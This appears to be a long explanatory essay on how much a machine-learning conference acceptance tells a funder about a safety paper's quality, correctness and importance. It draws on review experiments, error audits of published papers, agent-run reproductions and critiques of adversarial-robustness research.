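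The same imbalance appears in percentage points. Before the decision, the average paper has a 22.7% chance of acceptance by a second committee. An acceptance raises this estimate by 26.7 points, and a rejection lowers it by 7.8. These changes must cancel out on average, because a reader who expected the decision to raise their estimate should have raised it already. Since 22.7% of papers are accepted and 77.3% are rejected, the weighted gain and loss are both about 6 points.

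The gap between the effects of an acceptance and a rejection is narrower for a reader who starts out confident. From a starting estimate of 80%, an acceptance adds 13 points and a rejection removes 10. A funder who thinks highly of a team for other reasons should therefore take its rejections nearly as seriously as its acceptances, though neither will change the estimate much.

### From quality to importance

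The calculations so far concern reviewers' opinions, but a funder usually wants to know whether a paper matters for safety. The correlation r measures how closely the quality that reviewers agree on tracks a paper's importance for safety. If r is 1, both rank papers in the same order, and if r is 0, they are unrelated.

Suppose that reviewer-shared quality and importance each follow a bell curve across the submitted papers, and that a decision is evidence about importance only because it is evidence about that quality. Then a paper s standard deviations above average in quality is, on average, r × s standard deviations above average in importance.

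The median accepted paper in the 2027 simulation is at the 75th percentile of quality, 0.67 standard deviations above the middle of the pool. Its expected importance is therefore about 0.7r standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between quality and importance. With an assumed r of 0.3, that is 0.2 standard deviations, or about the 58th percentile of importance. The median rejected paper is at the 38th percentile of quality and the 46th for importance.

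Nobody has measured r for safety research, so trying several values is better than trusting one. The last column of the table below is for a funder looking for the most important tenth of papers. Before the conference decides, any paper has a 10% chance of being one of them.

| Assumed r | Typical accepted paper, percentile of importance | Typical rejected paper, percentile of importance | Chance that an accepted paper is in the top tenth for importance |
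|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 50th | 10% |
| 0.1 | 53rd | 49th | 11% |
| 0.3 | 58th | 46th | 14% |
| 0.5 | 63rd | 44th | 16% |
| 0.7 | 68th | 42nd | 19% |
| 1 | 75th | 38th | 23% |

The last column also uses the simulation's correlation of 0.60 between a paper's average rating and its reviewer-shared quality. The average rating's correlation with importance is then 0.6r. At an r of 0.3, a paper in the most important tenth has a 44% chance of acceptance and any other paper has a 31% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.4 for an acceptance, and it is 0.8 for a rejection. The same decision is much weaker evidence about a paper's importance than about reviewers' opinions of it.

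Even with a perfect correlation (r = 1), fewer than a quarter of accepted papers would be in the top tenth, partly because a conference that accepts 32% of papers has to take many from outside it. The correlation could also be negative, if reviewers tended to prefer papers that do less to prevent harm. Acceptance would then count slightly against a paper's importance.

Citations offer a rough comparison for r, though they measure other researchers' attention rather than reduced harm. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations to its submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

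These correlations use the scores papers received, which depend partly on which reviewers they happened to get. In the 2014 experiment, the average scores from two committees correlated at 0.55. If the committees were equally noisy, one committee's average score would correlate at about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with reviewer-shared quality. Dividing 0.22 by 0.74 gives 0.30 for the rejected papers, and the same correction gives 0.07 for the accepted ones. Both are probably lower than the correlation across all submissions, because each group covers only part of the range of scores.

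ICLR's figures are higher. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found that the rank correlation between scores and citations fell from 0.58 for the 2017 conference to 0.47 for 2020. For ICLR 2024, *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accepted papers averaged 19.4 citations, against 8.6 for papers chosen at random from all submissions. But publication at a well-known conference attracts readers and therefore citations, so comparisons that mix accepted and rejected papers exaggerate how well reviewers predicted influence.

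An r of 0.3 is thus plausible for citations. It could be higher or lower for safety importance, depending on what reviewers reward and how a paper would reduce harm.

### Earlier rejections that the reader cannot see

A published paper shows which conference accepted it, but not which ones rejected it. Authors often submit rejected work elsewhere within weeks. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them. Other venues had published 427 of these, including 72 at AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. ICML later published 33, NeurIPS 15 and ICLR 13.

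Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from an acceptance, because they give a weak paper more chances to meet generous reviewers. Suppose a stronger paper has a 50% chance of acceptance per submission and a weaker paper has a 15% chance, close to the 2021 figures. The chance that at least one of three committees accepts the paper is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, for the stronger paper and 1 − 0.85³, or 38.6%, for the weaker one. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.3 with one submission to 2.3 with three.

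| Submissions the authors are willing to make | Stronger paper gets in | Weaker paper gets in | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 75% | 28% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 39% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |

A reader who starts from 22.7% and suspects that the refusal paper would have been submitted up to three times should therefore move to about 40% after the acceptance, instead of 49%.

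The correction is larger when the reader knows the paper was rejected earlier. Two rejections followed by an acceptance have a combined ratio of 0.59 × 0.59 × 3.3, or about 1.2, which barely changes the reader's belief. The ratio of 2.3 applies when the reader knows only that the authors would have kept submitting after a rejection. It is higher because some of those papers were accepted on the first attempt.

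The arithmetic assumes that a paper's chances stay the same from one round to the next. Authors who use the reviews to fix an experiment resubmit a better paper, and its eventual acceptance is evidence about the fixed version. It also assumes that everyone is equally persistent. If researchers with stronger papers tried up to three times while those with weaker ones gave up after one rejection, the ratio would rise to 5.8.

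The little evidence there is suggests that resubmitted papers do well. Tran and colleagues found that in each year from 2017 to 2020, ICLR accepted papers more often if they had been online for more than three months before the deadline. They think other conferences had probably rejected many of these papers. The papers may have done better because they had been revised, or because researchers with good work are more likely to keep submitting it. But some papers may have been online early because their authors were confident enough to post them before submitting them anywhere, so the comparison cannot show how large the correction should be.

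*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) treats the same problem from the conference's side. It defines the "resubmission gap" as the difference between the standard a conference sets and the standard that accepted papers meet once rejected papers have been resubmitted. A conference could raise its stated standard to compensate, but a reader who looks only at that standard or the acceptance rate would still misjudge the papers.

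Some conferences have asked authors to disclose earlier rejections. NeurIPS did so in 2020, when it required authors to declare what they had changed. Reviewers who know about a rejection may judge the paper more harshly. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) found such a bias among novice reviewers. When that happens, the second decision partly repeats the first, and multiplying the two ratios counts some of the same evidence twice.

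In 2024, NeurIPS rejected a now well-known paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety alignment of language models. ICLR gave it a best paper award in 2025, and its senior author said publicly that the key contributions had not changed significantly in between. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), a position paper, cites this case alongside older ones, such as NeurIPS's 2014 rejection of knowledge distillation, now a standard method for training a small model to imitate a large one. People remember these rejections because the papers became famous, so they show that committees reject excellent work, which a likelihood ratio of 0.6 already implies, but not how often this happens.

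### Acceptance rates by topic

An acceptance is weaker evidence in a topic where committees are lenient. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences in leniency across 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026, grouped by the words in their titles and abstracts. Among the 146 largest topics, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for modelling 3D scenes.

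Those rates could differ because some topics attract better papers, so Xu and colleagues compared papers with nearly the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5.0, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful had 6.6%. But picking the extremes out of 55 topics exaggerates the difference, and the figures pool six years, across which the same score led to different decisions.

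Their figures for 2026 alone are a better guide. At a score of about 5.0, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. Chance would produce much of that, since two topics with 100 papers each and the same true acceptance rate of 50% would typically differ by about 5 points. Topic does seem to have some real effect, because adding it to a model that already contained the score and the year improved predictions of acceptance by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028 in the stricter version of the test).

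Suppose that the whole 6-point difference reflected leniency and applied equally to stronger and weaker papers. Their chances of acceptance might then be 53% and 18% in the lenient topic, a likelihood ratio of 2.9, and 47% and 12% in the strict topic, a ratio of 3.9. An acceptance would raise the probability that a paper is one of the stronger ones from 22.7% to 46% in the lenient topic and 54% in the strict one. This correction is smaller than the one for three attempts at publication, and it probably overstates the effect, because the 6-point gap is for papers near the middle of the scale, where scores predict decisions least well.

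Papers with equal scores may also differ in quality. Reviewers in one field may give high scores less readily, and an area chair who knows this would be right to accept papers with lower scores from that field. Xu and colleagues could not tell such sensible adjustments from arbitrary ones. A reader should adjust the likelihood ratio only for leniency, and the base rate if a topic attracts better papers.

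The correction looks small for safety research. ICLR 2024 had an area called "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". Zhang and colleagues put its acceptance rate at 30%, against 31% for all the ICLR 2024 papers they studied, 32% for robotics and 50% for learning theory. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) counts 535 papers in the area, so the sampling error on the 30% is about 4 points either way.

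There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, the area combined safety with fairness and privacy, and authors could submit safety papers to other areas, such as generative models. Second, Xu and colleagues list "Societal/Fairness", a 2024 label, among the three with the most extreme disadvantages, which is hard to reconcile with a rate one point below average, though they warn that unclear definitions may be partly responsible. Until someone separates out the safety papers, it is best not to adjust the ratio.

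Older figures are even less reliable. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports an acceptance rate of 53.33% for papers on black-box adversarial attacks, which make a model fail without access to its internals, and 10.53% for papers on learning from few examples. Those percentages would fit 8 acceptances out of 15 papers and 2 out of 19.

How fashionable a topic is may affect acceptance more than its broad research area. Xu and colleagues selected ten fast-growing topics, including hallucination mitigation and the use of language models as judges, and ten established topics with little or no growth. In 2025 ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers in the fast-growing topics and 27.5% in the established ones. By 2026 the gap had shrunk from 13 points to 8. Graph learning moved from 4.9 points above the conference's average acceptance rate in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026. A correction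 based on last year's rates could therefore shift an estimate in the wrong direction.

A different judge would also favour different topics. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare ICLR 2024 submissions in pairs, then ranked them all from the results. If this system had accepted as many papers as ICLR did, it would have taken 51% of submissions in the societal area and only 12% of those in learning theory. The model may have been biased towards practical subjects or unable to follow the proofs, so its list is no better a guide to importance than ICLR's. Both lists depend on the judges' preferences as well as on the papers.

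### Papers with no acceptance

Much safety research is never submitted to a conference, so a paper without an acceptance has not necessarily been rejected. If the refusal team had only posted its paper online, there would be no decision and therefore no ratio to apply.

The reader usually does not know whether the authors submitted the paper. Suppose that authors send half of all papers to a single conference, regardless of quality, and that the chances of acceptance are still 50% for a stronger paper and 15% for a weaker one. A stronger paper then goes unaccepted 75% of the time and a weaker one 92.5% of the time, so the lack of an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for a known rejection. If authors submit only one paper in ten, the ratio is 0.96, and the reader can ignore the lack of an acceptance.

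The choice not to submit a paper can be evidence of its quality, but what it suggests depends on who wrote it. A company team may publish a report on its own website because it doesn't need a conference, while a student may hold back a paper that a supervisor thinks is weak. If authors submitted 20% of the stronger papers and 80% of the weaker ones, the ratio for a missing acceptance would be 1.02, so the absence would be almost no evidence either way. A recent preprint may also lack an acceptance because it is still under review.

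Searching for a record of the rejection rarely helps, because few authors release the reviews of a paper that NeurIPS rejected. When Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their study on NeurIPS 2024, they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, out of roughly 15,650 submissions. This public record makes it look as if NeurIPS accepted almost everything. Even Cortes and Lawrence, who had the conference's own list of rejected papers from 2014, found no trace of 584 of them.

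ICLR is the exception, because it publishes rejected papers with their authors' names after review. A search there can show that a paper was rejected, or that it was withdrawn, which is a different outcome. By ICLR's count, the 2026 conference had about six withdrawals for every ten rejections.

A withdrawal after the first reviews is evidence against a paper. At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest tenth by first-round score and only 0.5% of those in the top tenth. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that authors withdrew about 9% of the papers in the top quarter by reviewer-shared quality. Since authors withdrew 25% of all reviewed papers, they must have withdrawn about 31% of those in the other three quarters. A withdrawal therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 for a paper being in the top quarter. The estimate assumes that authors decided on their scores alone.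 Some may have withdrawn good papers to meet another conference's deadline or accept a journal's offer, but the public record doesn't give reasons for withdrawals.

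## Checking whether an accepted paper is correct

The likelihood ratios calculated so far concern reviewers' opinions. Acceptance is stronger evidence that a paper is correct when reviewers catch more errors, which depends on how closely they check it.

### What reviewers check and what they skip

ICML expects reviewers to compare a paper with earlier work and check whether it supports its claims, which can mean verifying proofs and asking whether the experiments test the hypotheses. ICML warns that this checking is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing.

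Reviewers can submit a review without checking the paper's details carefully, and they can report this on the confidence scale. Those who choose level 1, 2 or 3 ("fairly confident") state that they did not check the details carefully, and the description of level 4 does not mention checking. NeurIPS and ICML use this wording today, and it was already in the NeurIPS 2021 form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reproduce. Published reviews normally include the confidence scores. If no reviewer of a theory paper chose 5, none of them has claimed to have checked the proofs carefully.

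Newer review forms give readers more detail. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers gave each paper a single overall rating, so a low rating could mean that the paper was wrong or merely dull. Reviewers now give a separate rating for soundness at ICML and for "quality" at NeurIPS.

Reviewers rarely run a paper's code. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and neither conference's 2026 form has a question about whether the reviewer ran it. NeurIPS also warns reviewers that submitted code may be insecure and recommends running it only on an isolated system. Repeating all the experiments would often cost too much. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 at about $8,900.

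In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist on which authors state whether their paper includes the information others need to repeat the work. Reviewers may consult it, but NeurIPS tells them that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also launched a challenge that year, inviting independent teams to test accepted papers. The position paper *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the challenge drew 173 entries. The conference accepted 1,427 papers, so the entries covered at most about 12% of them.

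### What review catches

Review stops some seriously flawed papers. In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS planned to accept any duplicated paper that either committee accepted, unless the other committee found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Four papers failed this test, including one that a committee had recommended as a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether the flaws in two more papers were fatal, and NeurIPS accepted both on conditions the committees set together.

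One committee had accepted each of the four papers, so about 1% of the experiment's 401 acceptances were of papers in which the other committee found a fatal flaw. The true share of accepted papers with such flaws is probably higher, because both committees can miss the same error. The experiment also does not show how many flawed papers both committees caught.

Organisers can use software to catch some problems. For its 2026 conference, ICLR extracted the references from every submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web, because language models sometimes invent publications. The software wrongly flagged many real references, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then the program chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a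 confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. The check removes papers whose authors were careless with their sources, but it doesn't detect errors in the research itself, such as a false theorem.

Committees also accept papers with faults they know about. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares an automated score for manuscripts with the decisions at ICLR 2026. It describes papers chosen for oral presentation that scored badly because of a weak theoretical claim or a theory whose assumptions did not match practice. Human reviewers had often raised the same objection, but the committees decided that the contribution outweighed it. A reader can therefore learn about an accepted paper's errors from its published reviews.

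### Mistakes in 2,500 published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest search for errors that reviewers missed. They built a checker from GPT-5, a language model, and ran it on a random sample of papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. It then removed false alarms and marked some mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could change results, alter how a reader interprets them or seriously confuse a typical reader. It did not assess novelty, writing quality or choices of experimental design, so an unfair comparison with a rival method would not count as a mistake.

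| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.5 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.7 | 30.8% |
| TMLR 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.3 | 36.0% |

The 2,500 papers had an average of 4.7 mistakes each, and 99.2% had at least one. Mathematics accounted for 54% of the mistakes.

TMLR has the highest rate even though its reviewers concentrate on correctness. This does not show that they are worse at catching mistakes, because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when the checker found fewer mistakes per paper, and TMLR papers may be longer. At NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files explain some of that rise, since NeurIPS did not require appendices in the main PDF until 2024. But Bianchi and colleagues also found an increase when they checked just the first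 ten pages of each paper.

The mistakes vary widely in importance. One ICLR 2022 paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which both the checker and a human reader considered minor. In an ICLR 2020 paper on control, a proof relied on an undefined ratio between two probability distributions, which invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The "substantive" label is broad. It covers an ICLR 2018 paper that overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, which could mislead readers but did not make the paper's results wrong.

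### How far to trust the checker

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision, which is the share of flagged mistakes that are real. They randomly selected 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, examined all 316 flagged mistakes, and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The false alarms came mostly from unusual notation and from errors in converting PDFs to text, such as a lost square-root sign. The people who judged the checker had also built it, which may have made them generous.

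The label "substantive" is less reliable. The checker called 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, and the researchers agreed about 62 of those. If false alarms were as common among substantive flags as among all flags, about 68% of substantive flags (0.832 × 62/76) identified real, substantive mistakes. The researchers also considered 24 mistakes substantive that the checker had called minor.

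Recall is the share of real mistakes that the checker finds. To measure it, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. On average, the checker found 60% of the planted mistakes. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

Planted mistakes may be easier to find than mistakes that authors and reviewers overlooked. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which no model exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision at finding errors serious enough to need a published correction. That study used a different test, so its figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a recall of 60% is optimistic.

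The share of accepted papers with a substantive mistake could be higher or lower than the table shows, because false alarms and the broad label raise the figures while missed errors lower them. A reasonable estimate is that roughly a quarter to a third of accepted papers contain a mistake worth correcting before anyone relies on the affected result. Fewer will have a false main conclusion, since Bianchi and colleagues judged that most of the flagged mistakes left the conclusions intact.

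### Are accepted papers more often correct than rejected ones?

Bianchi and colleagues tested only published papers, so their study gives an error rate for accepted papers but not for rejected ones. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

Someone who wants to know how likely an accepted NeurIPS paper is to be free of flagged substantive mistakes can use the first rate, 69.2%, directly. The likelihood ratio is useful for comparing an accepted paper with a preprint, because it measures how much evidence acceptance adds. The table below shows the ratio for several assumed error rates among rejected papers, at a conference that accepts 25% of submissions.

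| Rejected papers with a flagged substantive mistake (assumed) | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance, for having no such mistake | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (same as accepted papers) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.74 |

The hypothetical pool of 50 safety papers had a ratio of 2 for correctness. For the ratio to be 2 here, about 52% of rejected papers would have to contain a substantive mistake. The ratio could also be below 1 if ambitious papers with long proofs both contain more mistakes and impress reviewers more.

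No published study appears to have run the same error check on accepted and rejected papers. Two studies from 2026 come close by comparing what reviewers wrote. One of them, *PRAIB* (2026), which studies machine-assisted reviewing, counted the separate weaknesses listed in 804 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviews of rejected papers listed 5.93 on average, only 13% more than the 5.24 in reviews of accepted papers. But these are criticisms rather than confirmed errors, and one serious error matters more than several complaints about wording.

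*AppliedScientist* (2026), which presents a system for revising papers automatically, used a language model to classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. The problem was the idea in 35% of the rejections (for example, too little novelty or significance), the execution in 48%, and both in 17%. Execution problems included missing comparisons, weak evidence, unsupported claims and unclear writing. About a third of the rejections are therefore no evidence of an error, and many of the others concern weak evidence or poor writing rather than a false result. So acceptance is probably only modest evidence that a paper is correct, and a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 is a reasonable guess until someone measures it.

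### Rerunning accepted papers

A checker that reads only a paper's text can't tell whether its experiments would give the same results if someone repeated them. In 2026, several groups used AI agents to repeat experiments from many accepted papers.

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 orals from ICML 2026. Its agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with the paper. They reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 papers and more than 40% in 34. It is unclear how many papers these counts are out of. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, whereas 机器之心 gives 105 completed reruns. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark.

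Some failures exposed discrepancies. One paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Other failures had ordinary causes, such as missing files or outdated software. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since taken offline.

A larger effort gave more mixed results. In *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face invited anyone to reproduce ICML papers with a coding agent during 19 days in July and August 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 accepted papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, reproduced 266 papers (12%) in full, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between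 a paper's theory and its code.

These percentages are not error rates for ICML, because participants chose which papers to check and an automated judge assessed the results. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers offered a prize for the best falsification, which gave participants a reason to look for errors. But the organisers also rechecked every claimed falsification, and withdrew one after discovering that the participant had compared running times in different units.

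Many failed reruns reflect the agent's limitations rather than the paper's. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When authors had released code, data and trained models, the best agent succeeded for 41% of papers. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and to 15% when it had to write the code. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents gave up early. Earlier work cited in *RECLAIM* reports that the researcher Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. His papers were older and may have been simpler, but the gap suggests that a patient expert would reproduce many of the results that the agents could not.

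Asking the authors also resolves many failures to reproduce a result. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a check of all 36 papers accepted by STAI-X 2026, a small conference that refused to publish any paper with unresolved problems. Authors stated beforehand what their code could reproduce. Of the 85 tables and figures that an agent failed to reproduce, 68 needed no action from the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment took too long. Of the 48 it reproduced, 3 still needed a clarification or repair. A rerun that gives the right numbers doesn't prove the result either, since a script may just print results the authors saved earlier.

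Comparing a paper with its code can reveal problems without a full rerun. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to do this for 100 randomly chosen experimental papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, and the agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper. Eleven researchers judged a sample of 120 findings and considered only 10% wrong or trivial. In only 8% of papers, the agent found the code behind every result it traced. In most of the others, even a reader with time to run the code could not check every result.

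Users find some of the problems. *ReproRepo* (2026) found complaints about reproducibility on GitHub, where most authors post their code, for 1,149 of 12,686 accepted papers (9%). This percentage does not measure how many papers have problems, because a small set of heavily used projects accounts for many of the complaints, and many repositories may never have had a serious user.

These efforts all examined only accepted papers, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about the likelihood ratio for correctness. They do show that acceptance does not guarantee that another team can obtain the same results.

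### Prominent papers that others contested

Award-winning papers can still draw serious criticism. In their position paper calling for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collected well-known papers that other researchers had disputed.

*Privacy for Free*, one of ICML's outstanding papers of 2022, is the award-winner closest to safety. It studied dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, and claimed that a model trained on the condensed data would perform well while protecting the privacy of the people in the original data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that statistical tests showed no more privacy than a naive method gave, and that an established method of private training did better. They also objected that the proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion. A reviewer could verify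 every line of such a proof and still miss the problem, because the fault is in the assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues report no reply from the paper's authors.

A mathematical error also entered research on aligning language models. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, which OpenAI researchers published at NeurIPS in 2020, used "best-of-n" sampling: a model writes n answers, and a second model trained on human preferences picks the best. The paper gave a formula for how far this moves the output away from the original model's, measured as a KL divergence:

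KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula cannot always be exact. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing the better of two answers changes nothing, so the divergence is 0, but the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. Later work showed that the formula is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, so the practical effect may be small. But other researchers had used it to study how optimising too hard for a learned reward makes answers worse. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct calculation would change those results.

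*Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2023, drew a different objection. Francesco Orabona claimed that its core contribution was already eight years old and that earlier work contained stronger guarantees. Orabona co-wrote the position paper, so its account of the dispute is not independent. If he is right, the committee misjudged D-Adaptation's originality, but that is no reason to doubt that the theorem is correct.

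### Why conferences seldom correct the record

A journal can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that machine-learning conferences have no permanent editorial board to do this, and a new team of organisers takes over each year. Authors rarely withdraw a published paper, even after admitting a mistake, and conferences generally can't force them to. NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication for breaches of its code of ethics, but an honest error in a proof would not normally breach that code.

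Critics also have little to gain. A researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a poorly tuned rival, but he described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but few people read them. Schaeffer says he used a public comment to show that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but someone more senior overruled the decision and the paper became a spotlight. The position paper acknowledges that such stories probably have another side.

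None of the three conferences appears to have created a track for refutations by December 2026. The closest is a "Negative Results" category in the NeurIPS main track, for papers that help explain a negative result. NeurIPS warns authors that the standard for this category is high. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has a track for papers that independently implement and validate work it published earlier. A refutation may exist only as a preprint or a blog post, so the lack of a correction on a conference's website is almost no evidence that a paper is correct.

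### Checks a reader can make

A reader can check a safety paper for several common faults without rerunning its experiments. The refusal paper, whose method reduced the success rate of disguised requests from 40% to 5%, can serve as an example.

- Baselines: look for a comparison with the simplest existing alternative, tuned with equal care. The refusal team should compare its training with a basic filter that screens requests before they reach the model. If the filter also gets the rate down to 5%, the new method has added little.
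- Number of models: a result from one model may depend on a quirk of that model. Tests on several models of different sizes, from different developers, make this less likely.
- Statistical uncertainty: find out how many cases lie behind each percentage. If 1 of 20 test requests got through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. If 10 of 200 did, the range is 3% to 9%. Both papers would report 5%. The authors should also repeat the training, because a single run may have been lucky.
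- Released code: see whether the repository contains the script and data behind the main result, and whether its settings match the paper. Users' complaints on the same site may reveal that others have tried and failed.
- Conclusions: compare the abstract with what the authors tested. An experiment on known kinds of disguise can support the claim that the model resists those disguises. It cannot support the claim that the model resists new ones, or that it is safe to release.

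## Checking whether the result matters for safety

A safety paper can pass all those checks and still do little to prevent the harm it describes. The refusal paper, for example, does little if the attacker retrains the model. A reader who cares about harm has to ask whether the threat is realistic, whether the experiment measures it, whether the model became safer or just more capable, and whether the result will still hold when models are stronger. The committee may have skipped these questions.

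### Is the threat realistic?

One branch of machine-learning security produced dozens of papers about an attack that hardly anyone had reason to use. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model mistakes a cat for a dog. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the papers that proposed defences. Well over fifty assumed that the attacker is given a randomly chosen image, may change it only by a tiny amount, and wins if the model mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a compelling one.

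The most common example in the papers was a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to alter the sign subtly. He can cover it with a picture of a different sign, put a bag over it or knock it down, all without any knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars must plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over. A classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs slightly worse might not make the roads any safer.

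Gilmer and colleagues also described real attackers. People who illegally stream boxing matches alter the video to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate obvious cropping. Spammers build an image from scratch instead of adjusting an existing one. These attackers have far more freedom than the standard contest allowed, so a defence that wins the contest may be useless against them. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one realistic situation that fits the rules of their experiment. They did not object to studying tiny changes for other reasons, such as understanding how models generalise.

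Some of the defences did not work even under the standard rules. By 2018, three follow-up papers had shown that 18 defences were weaker than first reported. Practitioners were not persuaded either. *Ares* (2022), a paper on a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic".

Many of these researchers now study language models, which people do attack in practice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the opposite problem in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which ICML accepted as a position paper for 2026. The older research used attacks that were unrealistic but precisely defined. A defence that failed against tiny changes would also fail against an attacker with more freedom, and researchers could compare two defences on equal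 terms. With language models, researchers usually let the attacker type anything, and some also let him retrain the model. This is more realistic, but nobody can search through every such attack, so a claim to have stopped them is very hard to test.

Rando and colleagues think a paper of this kind can be worth writing either because it exposes a real weakness or because it advances scientific understanding. They want authors to state which purpose they have in mind and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. For papers meant to advance understanding, they recommend small, well-defined problems, even artificial ones. This recommendation is in tension with the complaint from 2018, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the field gave up its toy problems because it was ready for real ones.

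A reader can judge the refusal paper without settling that dispute. A narrow test on known disguises is a sensible experiment if the team wanted to learn why models fail to recognise disguised requests. But if the team claims that its method keeps dangerous knowledge from determined attackers, the experiment has to include an attacker who retrains the model.

### Does the experiment measure the harm?

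Even when the threat is realistic, researchers may measure something only loosely related to it. In the adversarial-example papers, researchers wanted changes that people would not notice, but they measured the size of a change by adding up differences between pixels. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is usually a large change by this measure, yet hardly anyone would notice it. Other changes of the same measured size are obvious at a glance.

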